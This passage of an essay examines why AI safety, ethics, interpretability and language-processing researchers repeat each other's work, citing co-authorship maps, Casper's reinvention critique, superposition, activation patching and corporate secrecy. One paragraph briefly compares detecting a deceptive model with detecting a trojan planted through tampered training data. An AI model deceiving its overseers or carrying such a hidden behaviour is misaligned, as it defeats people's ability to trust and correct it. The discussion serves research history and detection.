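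Roytburg and Miller also describe the connection between the camps as fragile, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest paths across the divide. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent when they shuffled the labels at random, so most of the concentration does not depend on who is labelled safety or ethics. Their measure of distance is better evidence of a gap, though the gap is modest: 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

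The result also depends on what counts as safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their main focus. Safety grew from 0.5 per cent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025 and overtook ethics. When they reclassified Roytburg and Miller's papers, 81.1 per cent of the ethics papers kept their label, but only 27.3 per cent of the safety papers did. Silva and Oduro reserve the safety label for work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and put work on making narrower models robust and explainable in a separate category. Many of the papers that lost the safety label probably belong in that category, so much of the "safety" camp in the co-authorship network may have little to do with alignment.

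Silva is mainly concerned with what safety researchers leave out. Only 11 per cent of safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Communities this different may neglect each other's problems more than they duplicate each other's solutions. Scientists on opposite sides of the First World War similarly came to work on different topics.

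*Researching Alignment Research* (Kirchner et al., 2022) mapped 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 preprints by grouping them into five clusters with similar wording. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints. Similar wording doesn't show that one writer read the other, since two people who reach the same idea independently may also describe it in similar words. Shallow Review's *Methodology* describes a more recent map, which covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts work by research agenda. It can help researchers find others working on similar agendas, but it doesn't show whether they have read each other's work.

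Researchers who rarely write papers together may still read one another's work. Russell cited Rust's work on inferring goals, though the two never co-authored a paper. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites forum posts from 2019 and 2020, company blogs and a 1962 RAND Corporation memorandum. None of that reading would appear in a co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller avoided using citation data because citations are a noisy sign of what researchers take from a paper, but they acknowledge that their method misses this kind of influence.

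### Complaints of reinvention

Researchers' own accounts give more direct evidence of who has read what. One of the sharpest is from Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT (AXRP, 2023). In *EIS V*, Casper (2023) argued that people who study interpretability for AI safety had reinvented, reframed or renamed several lines of older research. Casper had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects without reading much first. Only four of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability that Casper had co-written drew significantly on this community's work.

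One example in the post is contrast-consistent search, a method that looks inside a model for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. Casper complains that its inventors didn't discuss earlier work on probing, which means training a small classifier to read information from a model's activations. In another example, Casper argues that detecting a deceptive model is almost the same technical problem as detecting a trojan, a hidden behaviour that somebody plants by tampering with the training data. A commenter replied that deception is a fuzzier category, since a deceptive model doesn't have to suddenly behave very differently when it sees a particular cue.

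Casper also compares the search for a network's internal mechanisms to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to fit a specification. The comparison is a useful warning, because program synthesis is notoriously hard to scale. But as another commenter pointed out, "reinventing" is too strong a word. Researchers who overlook a similar problem in a neighbouring field haven't necessarily repeated any of that field's results.

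Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) explains how two groups came to study the same models separately. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, had been examining the insides of neural networks since about 2016 and had their own workshop by 2018. In 2020 Chris Olah, who worked on image models, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of a network's internal circuits from the usual method in computer vision, which was to highlight the pixels that most affected a model's answer. Studying circuits was new in that field. When Olah's circle turned to language models in 2021, others were already studying them with similar goals and methods.

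Machine learning researchers had not been reading much language-processing research. At one leading machine learning conference in 2020, more than three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any of the main language-processing conferences. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability later started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. Language-processing researchers were no better informed about the newcomers to interpretability, many of whom shared their results only on forums and chat servers.

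Once the newcomers began to publish at conferences, language researchers complained on social media about seeing old ideas again. One of them, Jacob Andreas, joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". These complaints are evidence of missing citations, but the people making them often had a stake in the older work. Saphra and Wiegreffe also assign papers to the two communities partly by their lead authors' backgrounds and contacts, so two papers that use the same method can be assigned to different communities.

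### Superposition and entanglement

Casper's most detailed case concerns units in a network that respond to several unrelated things. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote about "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on disentangling them followed. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described such units, and in 2020 they called them "polysemantic" and used the term "superposition". Casper considers much of this work less novel than it looks.

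The two terms overlap but don't mean the same thing. For example, suppose a layer with two units has to represent two concepts. It could place each concept at 45 degrees to the units' axes, so that both units respond to both concepts. The concepts are then entangled, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them perfectly.

With three concepts and two units, no rotation can give each concept its own axis, but the layer can set the three directions 120 degrees apart. When one concept is active, a readout for either of the others gives −0.5, which the network can learn to treat as zero. When two are active, each registers at only half strength. This arrangement, called superposition, is worthwhile only if the concepts rarely occur together. Unlike entanglement alone, it raises the question of how many more concepts than units a network can store.

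A new vocabulary can therefore introduce a new question, as defenders of reframing say, though this question wasn't entirely new. According to Casper, in 1989 Simon Thorpe studied how a code can represent more concepts than it has dimensions, under the name "distributed coding". In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues described a word's several meanings as being in superposition, and called such words "polysemous".

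Casper says that Olah's group apparently knew of the work on entanglement, and their 2020 article mentioned it without a citation. They had renamed and extended a known problem, not independently rediscovered Bengio's idea. It is less clear whether they drew on Arora's work. The shared words suggest a common source, but "polysemous" is standard in linguistics and "superposition" in physics, so both groups could have borrowed them separately.

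One reader objected to Casper's post, arguing that reframing and even reinventing ideas is valuable. Casper agreed that some reframing is productive but thought the superposition vocabulary had caused confusion and isolated a generation of researchers. Later work partly supports both of them. The vocabulary helped start the wave of work on sparse autoencoders, though language researchers had been interested in sparse codes since at least 2018. By 2022 Olah's colleagues were discussing the older literature much more thoroughly, which suggests that the new terms didn't prevent them from finding it.

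### Activation patching

Activation patching is a way to find which part of a model is responsible for an answer. A researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", copies one activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. If it does, that activation probably carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

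According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, a popular 2022 guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in mechanistic interpretability, credited patching to a paper that Kevin Meng and colleagues published that year. But Jesse Vig and colleagues had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020, and so had Atticus Geiger and colleagues. The guide also classified patching as mechanistic but classified Meng's paper, which used patching to edit facts in a model, as not mechanistic.

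The method in 2020 and 2022 was essentially the same, so this case passes the test of sameness more easily than superposition does. It fails the test of independence because Meng and colleagues cite Vig's paper for the underlying analysis, which they extended. The error was in the guide, and it shows that a method can be misattributed within two years even when the later paper cites the earlier one.

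If two groups made the same discovery independently here, they were Vig's and Geiger's. Vig's group studied gender bias, and Geiger's studied whether models can identify when one sentence implies another. Both worked in or near the older language-processing community. It is unclear whether either group knew of the other's work before doing its own.

A commenter on Casper's post suggested that causal scrubbing was another repetition. Safety researchers introduced this method in 2022 to test an explanation of a network by replacing activations that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Geiger, Thomas Icard and Christopher Potts had already been developing a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a network. The commenter admitted to not having looked closely, and a shared aim does not make them the same discovery. Neither of the two repetitions that can be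 checked in detail is a clear case of people reaching an idea without knowing of the earlier work.

### How work fails to reach its readers

#### Forums and search terms

Anyone who searched conference proceedings for mechanistic interpretability research in 2022 would have missed most of it. *Unintentional AI safety research* cites a survey from that year by Thibodeau and colleagues, in which about half of respondents called the Alignment Forum their primary platform for sharing research. Some people in alignment also argued against formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Roytburg and Miller used bibliographies of conference papers, and Silva used official proceedings, so their maps leave out the same forum posts that outside researchers are likely to miss.

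Forum researchers had the opposite problem of having far too much to read. *Unintentional AI safety research* reports 22,822 English-language AI publications and patents for 2021 alone. Someone who doesn't know the right term has little chance of finding the few relevant ones. A search for "superposition" won't turn up an article on distributed coding, and Casper lists entanglement and semantic bottlenecking as other names for related ideas. Language models can now search by meaning as well as wording, so this should be the easiest barrier to remove.

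#### Company secrets

A search can't find work that a company keeps private. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's February 2026 account of how far AI might automate its research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the account relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. Anthropic published summaries of the results, but outsiders can't repeat the tests from the summaries.

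In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with access to internal data. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what was missing. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other researchers would most want to see evidence of that kind. Anyone who now studies the same question has to collect new evidence, and may unknowingly repeat an analysis Anthropic has already done.

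#### Deliberate non-disclosure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had adopted a broader policy eight years earlier. Its *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) announced that most new results would stay internal unless someone specifically decided to release them. MIRI worried that a better theory of how to direct powerful AI might also help people build it. It compared such a theory to probability theory, which nobody developed to classify photographs but which became central to the software that does.

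MIRI's other reasons were more practical. Its researchers thought that writing for outsiders would slow them down and that few people would benefit from half-formed ideas. They also reported thinking more freely in closed meetings, where they didn't have to consider whether each new idea was safe to publish. MIRI's announcement gave the example of Archimedes, who could do useful work in calculus thousands of years before anyone turned it into a method that people could pass on. On this view, some ideas get rediscovered because the people who first find them can't yet explain them, and publishing early drafts would not have helped.

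Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, complained in 2023 that the work of leading alignment researchers doesn't "stack". Most of the researchers he named published a great deal, so secrecy was probably not the main reason. But people outside MIRI can't build on results it keeps internal, and the long delays he anticipated in the announcement would make this more common.

Secrecy also distorts counts of rediscovery. If a company finds something in secret and a university group publishes it two years later, the public record contains only one discovery, even though two groups made it. Secrecy can therefore increase rediscovery while lowering the recorded count. Cavendish's unpublished discoveries became known only because people read his papers after he died, and companies may never open their papers to outsiders.

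### What repetition costs and what it is worth

Suppose a project takes 26 weeks, there is a chance *p* that somebody has already published the result, and a literature search would find it half the time. If a repeated result is worth nothing, the search saves 13*p* weeks on average. It is therefore worth spending only about three working days on the search when *p* is 5 per cent, but almost four weeks when *p* is 30 per cent. The advice to start projects quickly is reasonable for someone with a problem that few people have studied, but someone who has entered a field with an older, related literature can lose weeks of work by following it.

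Repeating other people's mistakes may be the larger problem. Language researchers discovered in 2018 and 2019 that a probe can seem to find information that a model doesn't contain. Without proper controls, many probes appeared to extract more from random representations than from trained ones, because the probes themselves had learned the task. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the newer methods have many of the same weaknesses, and that recent calls to check sparse autoencoders by intervening on the model echo earlier work on probes. A newcomer who knew that history could include the controls from the start.

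Repetition still has some value when the second group reaches the result by a different route. Rust and Ziebart derived the same rule for noisy choices from different assumptions, which let researchers see that the rule doesn't depend on either account of why people choose erratically. Two groups that test the same claim with separate code and data also provide a check that one group can't provide alone. But a second result adds little if both groups used the same model, data and flawed probe.

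Outsiders may also contribute because they don't know a field's usual methods. Language researchers had described individual attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. The circuits researchers, who came from computer vision, then studied how pairs of heads work together and found induction heads, which help a model that has read "ABABA" predict "B" by looking for what followed "A" before. Saphra and Wiegreffe, both from the language-processing side, say the discovery excited their community and credit the newcomers with much of interpretability's popularity. This doesn't show that the newcomers needed to ignore the older work, and they might have found induction heads sooner if they had known it.

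The communities have since begun to mix. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a research agenda, includes among its co-authors Casper, who had criticized the field's reading habits; Nanda, who wrote the guide that miscredited patching; and Geiger, one of the people who had used patching first.

### How to tell whether communication is the cause

If poor communication causes repetition, repetition should fall after a survey, a translation of terms, a shared index or something similar connects two groups. The earlier disclosure of US patent applications was a weak test of this, because inventors often don't read patents. A better test in alignment would follow researchers who had read the connecting work.

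Measuring a survey paper's effect would also require a comparison group. Suppose that 20 of every 100 new methods in one community repeat the other's published work before a survey appears, and 10 of every 100 do so afterwards. If the rate in a similar pair of communities without a survey falls from 20 to 16 over the same period, the survey probably accounts for about six points of the ten-point drop. The other four may come from a change in topics or better search tools.

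A survey also helps people notice old repetitions, so the number on record could rise just as researchers stop producing new ones. To correct for this, judges would have to date each case by when the second group started work, and use the same criteria for repetition before and after the survey. They should also count all the ideas each group develops, and count simultaneous discoveries separately, since groups that read each other may end up working on the same problems.

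A change in conference policy provides a natural experiment in interpretability. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main language-processing conferences, used to have a preprint policy that discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting papers, but had changed it by 2024. If the divide caused much of the repetition, later papers by researchers who started attending those conferences should repeat less of the older work than papers by similar researchers who stayed away. People who choose to attend may already be better read, so the comparison would have to include their earlier papers.

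AI agents would allow a cleaner test. In Chen and colleagues' system, an agent starts each attempt in a fresh session, with a memory file of its own earlier attempts. Researchers could give a literature survey to a random half of the teams and ask all of them for new methods. Judges who don't know which teams had the survey would then count how many of the methods had already been published. The survey would have to cover papers published after the model's training, because older ones may already be in its training data. If the teams with the survey repeat as many published methods as the others, missing information is probably not the cause of the repeats.
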